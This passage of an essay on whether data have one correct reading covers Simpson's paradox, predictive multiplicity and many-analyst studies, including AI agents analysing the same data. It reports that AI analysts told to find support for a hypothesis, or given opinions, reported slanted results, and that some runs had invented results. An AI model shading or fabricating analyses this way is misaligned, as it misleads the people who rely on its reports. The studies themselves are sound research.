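Kelly found it plausible that the argument also covers credences, so that two people with the same evidence about an election might reasonably give the Democrat 0.7 and 0.6. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, argues that it does not. Theorists of accuracy use scoring rules, which measure how far a credence is from the truth. One such rule gives a person with credence q a penalty of (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. If the claim has probability p on the evidence,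 the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q = p. Other standard rules weigh large and small errors differently, but their expected penalty is also lowest at q = p. So caring more about error gives nobody a reason to move from 0.7 to 0.6. Two hospitals could therefore accept a model's figure of 70% and still differ, without either being mistaken, over whether to announce a diagnosis.

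Later writers have asked what people gain by calling beliefs rational. Sinan Dogramaci and Sophie Horowitz argue that the practice spreads reliable rules of reasoning, so that people can depend on one another's testimony, and that it does this best if only one set of rules counts as rational. Julia Smith objects that people's actual practice may not be the best one, and that a community with several methods is safer if one of them is faulty. Her objection has some force when applied to a society in which everybody consults the same machine. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* argues that permissivists must explain when and why evidence is permissive, not just collect examples. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* (2026), by contrast, argues that if two people may rationally differ on the same evidence, a single person may also have more than one rational option.

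The dispute is unresolved, but even if Uniqueness is true, it helps a defender of the machine less than it might seem, because it is a claim about everything a person has to go on. That includes what she knows about hospitals, airlines and human nature as well as the dataset in front of her. Goldman's remark about jurors depends on this point. A person could hold that total evidence always supports one conclusion and that a spreadsheet alone supports none.

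Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, distinguish what evidence determines alone from what it determines together with a person's standards and background assumptions. Evidence alone may leave open what the person should believe, even when the combination settles it completely. Similarly, many computer programs return the same answer every time they are given the same data and settings. That answer depends partly on the settings, so its consistency doesn't prove that the data have only one reading. A program with other reasonable settings might return a different answer just as consistently.

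### The kidney stone table

A 1986 comparison of kidney stone treatments by Charig and colleagues, published in the *British Medical Journal*, has become a standard example in statistics. Treatment A is open surgery, while in treatment B the surgeon reaches the stone through a small puncture in the back.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
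| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A succeeded more often than treatment B with both small and large stones, yet B succeeded more often overall. The arithmetic is correct. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who discussed it in 1951.

The reversal happens because B's overall lead came from easier cases. Doctors used A for 263 of the 343 large stones and B for 270 of the 357 small ones, and large stones are harder to treat whatever the surgeon does. According to *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, 88% of treatments succeeded with small stones and 72% with large ones. That gap of 16 percentage points is much larger than the 5-point gap between the treatments overall.

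To compare the treatments fairly, an analyst can work out how each would have done with the same mix of patients. Small stones made up 51% of all cases, which gives

A: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.83

B: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.78.

The two overall success rates have almost exactly swapped. *Causal Confirmation Measures* makes the same adjustment and also finds A better. A patient who cares only about success should choose A.

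The same numbers in the table would make B the right choice if they had come from a different study. Suppose that A and B are two drugs, that a coin toss decided which drug each patient got, and that the hospital measured the stones after a week of treatment. Drug B shrinks stones, so after a week 270 of the 350 patients on B had small stones, against 87 of the 350 on A, and patients with small stones usually recover. An analyst who compared only patients whose stones had ended up the same size would leave out B's main benefit, which is that choosing it over A raises a new patient's chance of having a small stone after a week from 25% to 77%.

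*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains how to tell such stories apart. Judea Pearl is a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. He draws each story as a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. In the surgery story, one arrow runs from stone size to treatment, because doctors looked at the stone before choosing, and another runs from stone size to success. In the drug story, the first arrow runs from treatment to stone size instead.

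His rule, the back-door criterion, gives two conditions under which adjusting for a third variable is enough to reveal the effect of a treatment. The treatment must not affect the variable, and the variable must block every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment. Those paths carry associations that the treatment did not produce. Where both conditions hold, the effect follows from a formula:

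p(success | do(treatment)) = Σ p(success | treatment, size) × p(size),

where "do" means that somebody sets the treatment and does not merely observe it, and Σ means adding up over the small and large stones. This is the calculation that gave A 83% and B 78%. Stone size meets both conditions in the surgery story and fails the first in the drug story. Anyone who doubts the rule can program a simulation of a story, run a randomised trial on the simulated patients and compare the result. Pearl reports that the rule picks the correct column whatever numbers go into the simulation, as long as the arrows stay the same.

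The data do not show which way the arrows point, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) stresses that a diagram of the drug kind can generate any data that a diagram of the surgery kind can. The table alone is therefore not enough to decide which treatment to choose. In 1981, Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick similarly found that the same figures should lead to opposite decisions depending on whether the third variable was the sex of a patient or the height of a plant.

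Pearl shows that a machine cannot safely adjust for everything that came before the treatment, so knowing the dates is not enough. Suppose a clinic records who complains at the first visit. Anxious patients complain more and tend to ask for treatment A. Patients in severe pain also complain more, and they recover less often. Complaining has no effect on the treatment or the recovery, and anxiety and pain are unrelated among the clinic's patients as a whole. Among the patients who complained, though, anyone who is not in pain is probably anxious, so anxiety goes with less pain. An analyst who compared only these patients would find treatment A linked to better recovery even if it did nothing. Adjusting for the complaints would create this error even though they came before the treatment.

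Adding more variables does not reliably help either. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades. When the researchers separate the students by age, smokers get lower grades in every age group. When they also separate them by parents' income, smokers get higher grades again. Without knowing something about what causes what, nobody can say when to stop adding variables.

Complete reversals are probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations using random tables that put their probability at no more than 3%, although real datasets are not random. Reversals still occur in important data, such as figures from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A higher share of known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was higher in China. An analyst who adjusts for the wrong variable can also exaggerate a benefit or hide most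 of it without producing a reversal that would warn people to look again.

### Several explanations for the same data

Philosophers of science use the term "underdetermination" for cases where the evidence doesn't settle which theory to believe. For example, palaeobiologists disagree about the large plates along the back of *Stegosaurus*. Some think the plates regulated body temperature, others that they were for defence, and others that they helped the animals recognise one another, though all of them have the same fossils. Jackson and LaFore treat this as a case where the evidence permits more than one rational belief. They distinguish the modest thesis that the evidence available now leaves some theories undetermined, which is hard to deny, from the much bolder thesis that all possible evidence would leave every theory undetermined, which many philosophers doubt. The modest thesis is enough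 to raise a problem for the machine, because it has to reach its verdict with the evidence available now.

Different causal diagrams can fit exactly the same statistical pattern. For example, people who sleep in their clothes often wake up with a headache, but the link disappears among people who drank equally heavily the night before. This is what one would expect if drinking causes both. The same pattern would appear if sleeping in one's clothes caused the drinking and the drinking caused the headache. People reject the second explanation because they know the drinking came first, but a table with columns only for clothes, drinks and headaches does not record that order.

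In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman described a related problem in prediction. He named it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Suppose an analyst has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them, which can be chosen in 142,506 ways. One choice will fit the data best, but usually many others fit within 1% of it, and each makes different variables look important. Breiman found the same effect in decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions. He could remove a random 2 or 3% of the data and get a quite different tree with almost the same error on new cases. Researchers now call a collection of models that predict about equally well a Rashomon set.

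This matters mainly because the models in a set disagree about individual people as well as in their explanations. Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured this disagreement in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). One of their datasets, from the American news organisation ProPublica, recorded whether criminal defendants were arrested again. They took the most accurate model of a simple type and searched for competitors whose accuracy was at most one percentage point lower. One competitor gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of the people. Across all the competitors, 44% of the people would have received a different prediction from at least one model. A court that used the most accurate model could truthfully say it had picked the best one available, but for nearly half the defendants the prediction would have depended on a difference in accuracy of one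 percentage point or less.

The result also bears on a thought experiment by Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec that Julia Smith describes. Ten people in a room have the same evidence, and each has a different method of reasoning about it. For each hypothesis they consider, nine reach the right answer and one reaches the wrong one. Which person is wrong changes unpredictably, so every method is right 90% of the time. Titelbaum and Kopec argue that each person may rationally believe what their own method recommends, even when the methods conflict. Smith notes that a lot depends on whether such distinct and equally reliable methods exist outside thought experiments. Marx, Calmon and Ustun found something close to them, although their models were much less accurate than the people in the room.

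A defender of uniqueness can reasonably reply that once people in the room compare conclusions, or a court learns that rival models disagree about a defendant, they have new evidence and should become less confident. Julia Smith herself thinks that two people who learn that their equally reliable methods conflict should both suspend judgement. That may well be the one rational response. But a court can respond that way only if it knows about the disagreement, and it can't learn of it from a system that runs a single model and prints a single answer.

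### Whether enough data would end the disagreement

The best argument that data have a single correct interpretation is that people who start with opposing beliefs can come to agree as data accumulate. Suppose a new drug helps either 80% of patients or only 50%. An optimist gives the 80% hypothesis a probability of 99%, and a sceptic gives it 1%. Of the next 50 patients they observe, 40 recover. That result is about 15,300 times as likely if the drug helps 80% of patients as it is if the drug helps 50%. The sceptic's odds move from 99 to 1 against the 80% hypothesis to about 155 to 1 in favour, so both people now give it a probability above 99%.

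David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a very general version of this in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Suppose two people start with different probabilities, revise them by the usual rules, and see the same endless series of observations. If they agree at the start about which events have probability zero, each should be certain that their predictions about everything still to be observed will converge. This is a serious reply to the worry about built-in assumptions, because two machines with very different starting points may end up making the same forecasts where data are plentiful.

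The theorem needs its condition about zero probabilities. If the sceptic had given the 80% hypothesis a probability of exactly 0, no number of recoveries would have raised it, because zero times any number is zero. Designers impose such zeros whenever they build a system that can represent only certain possibilities. The logistic regression in the home-visit example could not represent rule B, so it would not have learned the rule from a million more patients. The theorem also concerns unlimited data, so a hospital with 700 patients cannot work out from the theorem alone how close it has come to agreement.

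Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, proposed a method in the 1960s that avoids ruling out possibilities by hand. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A program of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a program of 20 bits gets about one in a million. The method combines these programs' predictions to predict the next observation. Solomonoff later proved that if a computable rule generates the data, the method's errors soon become small. For yes-or-no data, the expected total of the squared errors over all predictions stays below roughly 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the true rule. If that program is 1,000 bits long, on average no more than about 35,000 predictions would ever be off by 0.1 or more.

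No computer can run this method exactly, because it would have to know what every possible program eventually does, but the method remains a useful ideal. The no-free-lunch theorems show that learning requires assumptions, and the method's preference for short programs is one such assumption. The method also needs a reference machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language, and a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The difference is never more than the length of a translator between the two languages, so it stops mattering once there are enough data. With less data it can matter a great deal, since a 100-bit translator allows a hypothesis's weights in the two languages to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰.

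Neither result shows that data can distinguish between hypotheses that make the same predictions. If two explanations of the drug trial both implied an 80% recovery rate, each patient's outcome would be equally likely under both, so a person's relative confidence in them would never change. Blackwell and Dubins proved that forecasts merge, but people can make identical forecasts for opposite reasons. Solomonoff's method does use length to rank two programs that always give the same output, but the ranking depends on the choice of programming language, and no observation can change it.

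The kidney stone table has the same problem. If the hospital had 7 million patients instead of 700, in the same proportions, it would know each success rate almost perfectly but still could not tell from the table whether the stones' size influenced the treatment or the treatment influenced their size.

### What narrows the choice

Often the quickest way to remove an ambiguity is to ask a more precise question. "Which treatment is better?" could mean several things. If an insurer knows only that a past patient had treatment B and wants to predict the outcome, the right answer is 83% in both the surgery story and the drug story, with no adjustment. If a new patient wants to know what would happen after choosing B, the answer is 78% in one story and 83% in the other. Statisticians use the term "estimand" for the exact quantity an analysis sets out to estimate. Many disagreements about data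 turn out to be about which estimand people had in mind.

Background knowledge narrows the choice further. Anyone who knows that surgeons examine the stone before they operate can rule out the drug story. A modern language model may have learned this from medical texts, and it could well choose the right adjustment without help. That is an advantage over a program that has only the numbers. But the model would then be relying on background beliefs as well as the data, and people can ask where those beliefs came from and whether they hold in this hospital.

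New data help when they address the disputed point, but more of the same data may not. One scan from before the treatment would help more in choosing between the two explanations of the kidney stone data than a million extra rows in the original format. In the Child Benefit case, the payroll check that HMRC dropped would have helped more than longer travel histories.

A single experiment can settle a question that any number of passive records would leave open, because it changes how the data come about. If a coin toss decides who gets which operation, about the same share of patients in each treatment group will have small stones, and the overall result cannot reverse the result within each stone size, except by chance. The two explanations also predict different trial results. Treatment A should do better by about five points if stone size guided the doctors' original choices, whereas B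 should do better by about five if the treatment changed the stones.

A machine that can run experiments can therefore remove some of the ambiguity itself. Ross King and colleagues built an early example, a laboratory robot called Adam, described in *The Automation of Science* (2009). Adam generated hypotheses about which genes in baker's yeast were responsible for certain enzymes, then grew strains of yeast to test them. An online shop runs a simpler experiment when its software shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors. Systems like these can find out which variable causes the other, whereas a system with only historical records would have to assume it.

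Even so, people or designers must decide which experiments are acceptable and what counts as success. No hospital can randomly give people large kidney stones, and HMRC cannot rerun the Pilbrows' holiday. Charig and colleagues counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or only tiny fragments remained after three months. A patient who would accept a slightly lower chance of success for a smaller wound could also reasonably choose treatment B in the surgery story, and a larger trial would not show that the patient was wrong.

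## What happens when many analysts study the same data

To find out how often competent analysts reach different conclusions from the same data, researchers give many analysts the same dataset and question, have them work separately, and compare their answers. In the best-known study, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they are, meaning a difference that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not. According to *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), the teams' estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89, which means slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, which means almost three times the odds.

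Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. The teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The differences that the organisers could identify between the teams and their methods explained less than 5% of the variance in results.

### A random sample of published claims

The organisers of such studies may have picked questions on which analysts were bound to disagree. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues took a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and chose one claim from each (*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). They recruited 457 analysts, who carried out 504 reanalyses, at least five for each claim. The analysts had the original paper and data, and used whatever method they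 thought best.

Aczel and colleagues compared the answers in two ways. One used Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so a d of 0.20 is a difference of three IQ points. With a margin of 0.05, or less than one IQ point, 34% of the reanalyses matched the original d. With a margin of 0.20, 57% matched.

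The other comparison used the analysts' own conclusions. In 74% of the reanalyses, the analyst concluded that the data supported the original claim. In 24%, the analyst found no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2%, the analyst found an effect in the opposite direction.

The figures of 34% and 74% differ because analysts can agree that an effect exists but disagree about its size. If the original paper reported a d of 0.40 and a reanalyst found 0.55, both would conclude that the effect is real, but the numbers would not match. Conversely, estimates of 0.12 and 0.09 match, but only one of them may be statistically significant.

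All the reanalysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 cases. If every reanalysis had had the same independent 74% chance of supporting its claim, five analysts would have unanimously supported only about 22 claims (0.74⁵ = 0.22). So the disagreement was concentrated in some of the claims. Nearly half of the claims from experiments got unanimous support, compared with less than a third of those from observational data. This would make sense if experiments leave analysts fewer decisions to make. Claims did no better when samples were larger or when analysts rated their own statistical expertise more highly.

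Some of the disagreement may come from mistakes, although peer evaluators who checked a subset of the reanalyses did not find that poor statistical practice explained it. But the analysts had all seen the original paper, which could have drawn them towards its method and inflated the agreement. Aczel and colleagues call it a myth that every dataset has "a single, uniquely appropriate analysis procedure". Their results support this claim about procedures, but a defender of the machine could fairly reply that outright contradiction was rare.

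### Whether the analysts were answering different questions

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the football data and argued that the teams had disagreed mainly because the question was unclear. Teams could take it to be about whether referees treat two otherwise similar players differently, or about whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall, perhaps partly because of the positions they play in. When Auspurg and Brüderl defined one question precisely, they found that the results varied only within a narrow range. If this explains the disagreement in general, the many-analyst studies show that people use the same data to answer different questions, and each question may still have one answer.

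In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents records of every trade from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the American S&P 500 share index. The agents were Claude models that could write and run programs. Each worked alone and tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed. The design copied a 2024 study in which 164 teams of finance researchers spent the equivalent of about 27 years of work. The agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

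One of the six hypotheses concerned the volume of trading. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it had grown by about 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it had shrunk by about 4.6% a year. Both can be true, because the price of a share in the fund rose. If 100 shares trade at $200 one day and 60 shares trade at $500 years later, the number of shares falls by 40% while the dollar volume rises from $20,000 to $30,000. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variance in the agents' estimates. The middle half of all the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that had made the same choice, the middle half spanned no more than 0.25 points.

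Specifying dollars or shares removes that disagreement, but another in the same experiment is harder to explain away. To test how efficient the market was, many agents measured how well one price movement predicted the next. Some kept the statistic's plus or minus sign, while others used its absolute value. The median estimate was a fall of 0.6% a year with the signs and a rise of 1.6% a year without them, although both groups meant to measure the same thing.

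A direct way to test the objection is to fix the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated, and see whether analysts still disagree. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did this with three datasets in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The first was the football data, for which every analyst had to estimate the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card. The second came from an experiment on whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third was a set of American election surveys, which the analysts used to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely.

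Four language models carried out the analyses, with five versions of the instructions. The standard version was neutral. A sceptical version told the model that the hypothesis was probably false, and an enthusiastic one told it to feel convinced that the hypothesis was true. The other two told it to search for the defensible analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the stronger of these added that the user did not care how it did so. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected those with invented results, an estimate of the wrong quantity or no proper measure of uncertainty. It passed 3,303 (67%).

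Even with a fixed estimand, runs that passed the audit reached opposite conclusions. On the television question, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The analysts had still chosen different control variables, regression methods and ways of combining survey years. The instructions also had a large effect. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the strongest demand for support than under the sceptical instructions, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the strongest demand and 21% under the sceptical instructions, which narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

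Most of that shift came from ordering the model to search for support. The sceptical and enthusiastic instructions, which only conveyed an expectation, produced only modestly different results. But in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), giving agents an opinion was enough to shift their results. Each agent received a short opinion, such as one for or against immigration, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It then fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and picked one to report. On the immigration and welfare question, agents with opposite opinions tended to report effects in opposite directions. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposite opinions that had studied the same data.

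The agents logged every step, so Miao and colleagues could see how the gap developed. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they chose what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report. For example, two agents found essentially the same negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it, and tried a model that removed them. That was a good reason to try another model, and the first agent could have thought of it too. The agents' beliefs had many chances to influence the results over ten rounds, which may be why they mattered more here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues.

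The gap between agents with opposite beliefs remained when Miao and colleagues fixed which quantity the agents had to estimate. A smaller gap appeared even in data they had shuffled to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

Auspurg and Brüderl are therefore right about part of the spread, and in cases like trading volume, nearly all of it. But an estimand specifies only what to estimate, not which records to drop, which variables to control for or how to calculate the uncertainty. An organiser can specify these too. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one of the human teams that had analysed the football data, the new estimates clustered around that team's original figure, but the human team had already made most of the choices.

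### Choices nobody lists and runs nobody repeats

Written reports leave out many of the choices that readers need to know about. Balaji and colleagues examined the code behind 204 of the AI analyses of the football data and 19 of the human teams' analyses. They found 317 points at which analyses diverged, with 777 options in total. Only 17 of these points were both seriously contested and reached by at least a quarter of the analyses. Of all the choices, the method of calculating standard errors, which express a result's uncertainty, best predicted whether an AI analyst would declare the hypothesis supported.

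Bertran and colleagues had made their own list of decisions for the same analyses, but it lacked 60% of the decision points that Balaji and colleagues found most often. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions appeared in an analyst's code but not in the accompanying report. These counts are rough because Balaji and colleagues used language models to read the code, and in one comparison, switching models roughly doubled the share of unreported decisions. Even so, anyone who lists the choices in an analysis beforehand will probably miss some that matter.

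A language model can also get different results when it repeats the same analysis. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models the routine task of working out from public records how often government bodies in the Canadian province of New Brunswick reappointed people, and whether the rate differed for bodies that made more appointments. They ran each combination of model, instructions and settings ten times, for 480 attempts in all. Results varied between identical attempts, even when temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, was zero.

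The variation came mainly from differences in how the models sorted tied records or treated missing names when preparing the data. Most attempts still found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, and only a few would have led a reader to conclude otherwise. Someone who ran the analysis once would therefore usually have got the common answer, but could not have known whether their result was an exception.

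### Whether review brings analysts together

If one analysis were clearly the best, expert criticism should move analysts towards it. Gao and Xiao tested this by having AI reviewers rate each of the 150 agents' reports and comment on its weaknesses. In response, 42% of the agents changed a measure. But the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis, because the agents were no more likely to move towards the middle of the group than away from it.

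The agents next saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents that ended up with the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but the way they converged gives little reason to trust the result. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agents persuaded by an argument about how to measure volume should have moved in one direction. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the exchange and attributed the convergence largely to imitation.

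Reviewers also struggle to settle such disputes because there is often no mistake to find. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer check their agents' 160 reports for serious errors, and 86% passed. They then gave each of 40 analyses to three people with doctoral-level training in statistics, who were not told that AI agents had done the work. At least two of the three accepted the analysis in 78% of cases. Analyses from both sides of each question passed. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another as well, so a different panel might have decided otherwise.

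### Running every defensible analysis

Since neither experts nor reviewers settle on one analysis, some statisticians recommend running all the reasonable ones. In a multiverse analysis, a researcher lists the defensible options at each step and runs every combination, or as many as is practical. Each combination, called a specification, is a complete set of choices from data cleaning to statistical test. Five steps with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 specifications. A specification curve plots the resulting estimates from lowest to highest, with the choices that produced each estimate marked below it.

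Miao and colleagues built a curve of 4,392 specifications that had passed review, taken from their agents' logs on immigration and welfare. About 71% of the estimates were negative and the rest were positive or zero. Measuring immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country made negative estimates more likely, while measuring it by new arrivals made positive ones more likely. The middle 95% of estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average reported margin of uncertainty for a single analysis. Someone who read only one of these analyses would have greatly underestimated how much the answer depended on the analyst, even after taking its stated uncertainty into account.

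A curve like this can also reveal selective reporting. For any published result, Miao and colleagues calculate an m-value, which is twice the share of acceptable analyses whose results fall at least as far out on the same side of the curve. If human researchers had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant results. This is consistent with people choosing striking results to report. But AI agents produced the comparison analyses, and about a fifth of the human analyses used methods the agents had not tried. Some human results may look extreme only because the agents overlooked a reasonable method.

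Gao and Xiao turned the idea into a procedure for checking published papers. One AI agent first reproduces a paper's main result from the original data. Another lists the choices the researchers could have made differently. A third judges which alternatives are valid and picks the appropriate significance test before anyone sees the results. A fourth runs the approved combinations, and a fifth checks its code. Gao and Xiao applied this procedure to ten studies from a leading management journal, at a typical cost of $56 each. The agents reproduced the main result of all ten, then ran 1,755 specifications.

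| Paper | Specifications | Same direction as published | Same direction and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% |
| B | 243 | 72% | 9% |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% |
| D, first outcome | 96 | 99% | 78% |
| D, second outcome | 96 | 40% | 7% |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% |
| F, main analysis | 96 | 100% | 67% |
| F, second analysis | 74 | 68% | 20% |
| G | 110 | 95% | 17% |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% |
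| I | 168 | 64% | 10% |
| J | 192 | 93% | 47% |

The direction of a published effect usually held up much better than its statistical significance. Paper C studied a policy that applied to whole areas, but calculated its uncertainty as if smaller units within those areas were separate tests of the policy. Correcting this left the size of the effect about the same but made most results insignificant. Paper E's problem was worse, because its effect came entirely from comparisons with places where the policy was already in force. Without those comparisons, most estimates had the opposite sign. The direction held up well in Paper A, where all 216 estimates were positive, although a typical estimate was only half the published size.

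The percentages can mislead without further checks. Nearly half the specifications for paper J were significant in the published direction, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it. A simple vote among specifications would have ranked it among the stronger papers.

Somebody also has to decide which analyses are defensible, and models differ on that too. A model from another developer repeated the whole procedure and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. The two models gave the same rating to 221 of the 334 options that both had listed. For paper H they chose different significance tests, both of which specialists use, and the share of specifications supporting the paper went from 0% to 38%. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst therefore chooses which specifications to admit instead of choosing just one. This is an improvement,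 because readers can inspect the list and argue about particular entries, but the verdict still depends on someone's choices. Gao and Xiao did not draw all ten papers at random, so their results do not show how much published research is fragile.

### What agreement among machines would prove

Agreement among a hundred AI analysts would be impressive if they had tried many different methods, but much less so if they all shared a habit. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a straight trend line to the data. None calculated relative changes from one period to the next, as 58% of the human finance teams had done in the earlier study. The instruction to find an average change per year may have encouraged the use of a trend line.

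AI analysts sometimes use as wide a range of methods as people do, or a wider one. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two coding agents each analysed the immigration and welfare data from the 73-team study 20 times. Codex used as wide a range of methods as the human teams had, and Claude Code used a considerably wider one. Both agents' conclusions broadly matched those of the human teams. The range therefore depends on the task and the model, and nobody can assume in advance that a group of machines has covered the reasonable options.

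In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Some of this may be due to faulty answer keys, because two models that both give the right answer will seem to share a mistake if the key is wrong.

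Later studies found the same problem in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used language models to judge which of two answers was better. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the models always err together. This was no lower than the 0.40 among judges from Google's Gemini family alone. Between leading models and models with openly available weights, the correlation was only 0.07.

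These correlations matter because the usual argument for taking a vote assumes independent errors. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Fifteen independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 95% of the time. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group of N correlated ones is worth:

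N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.42, fifteen models are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise the figure above 2.4. With a correlation of 0.07, fifteen models are worth about 7.6.

Even this formula can be too generous, because averages over pairs of models don't show how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of the questions in each of two tests, far more often than the correlations between pairs would predict. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was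 right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote could not identify which one.

Agreement between models is still evidence that an answer is right, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they erred independently and picked wrong answers at random, an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 2% of the time. With the error correlation of 0.42 and the 60% chance of matching when both are wrong, the probability that both are wrong is 0.2² + 0.42 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.107, and the probability that they share a wrong answer is 0.6 × 0.107 = 0.064. They are both right with probability 0.707, so an answer they agree on is wrong 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.707) = 8% of the time. That is well below the 20% error rate of one model alone, but four times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

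Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. The AI auditors and reviewers in the many-analyst experiments could have had this fault, so it is valuable that Miao and colleagues also asked people to check some of the reports.

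When machines' judgements are correlated, a second opinion can be worth little to the people they assess. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job by any standard, but an applicant the models wrongly marked down would have had few other firms to try.

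Gao and Xiao's market data show that agreement can be informative on one question and uninformative on another. They repeated the first stage of their experiment with 35 Codex agents, which come from a different developer than the Claude agents. On the gap between buying and selling prices, where it was clear what to measure, both groups found a typical fall of 6.2% a year. On trading volume, 34 of the 35 Codex agents counted shares, while the other used dollars and found growth of 5.8% a year. Anyone who consulted only the Codex agents would have seen near-unanimity about how volume had changed, and only the one exception would have shown them that volume could be measured in another way.

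## What could put a machine's verdict beyond challenge

The third step in the case for letting a machine replace human judgement is the claim that a machine can reach the correct interpretation so surely that no challenge could succeed. Agreement among machines cannot establish this, because fifteen language models can agree on an answer and all be wrong. People who call a verdict beyond challenge may mean that it has any of five properties.

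| Property | Meaning | Can such a verdict be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Infallible | The source never gives a wrong verdict | No |
| Reliable | The source is right in a large share of cases of this kind | Yes, occasionally |
| Checkable | People can test the verdict without taking the source's word for it | Yes, but a check can expose the error |
| Final by rule | Under a rule, the verdict settles the matter and nobody can appeal | Yes |
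| Closed to challenge | Rules or circumstances stop people from contesting the verdict | Yes |

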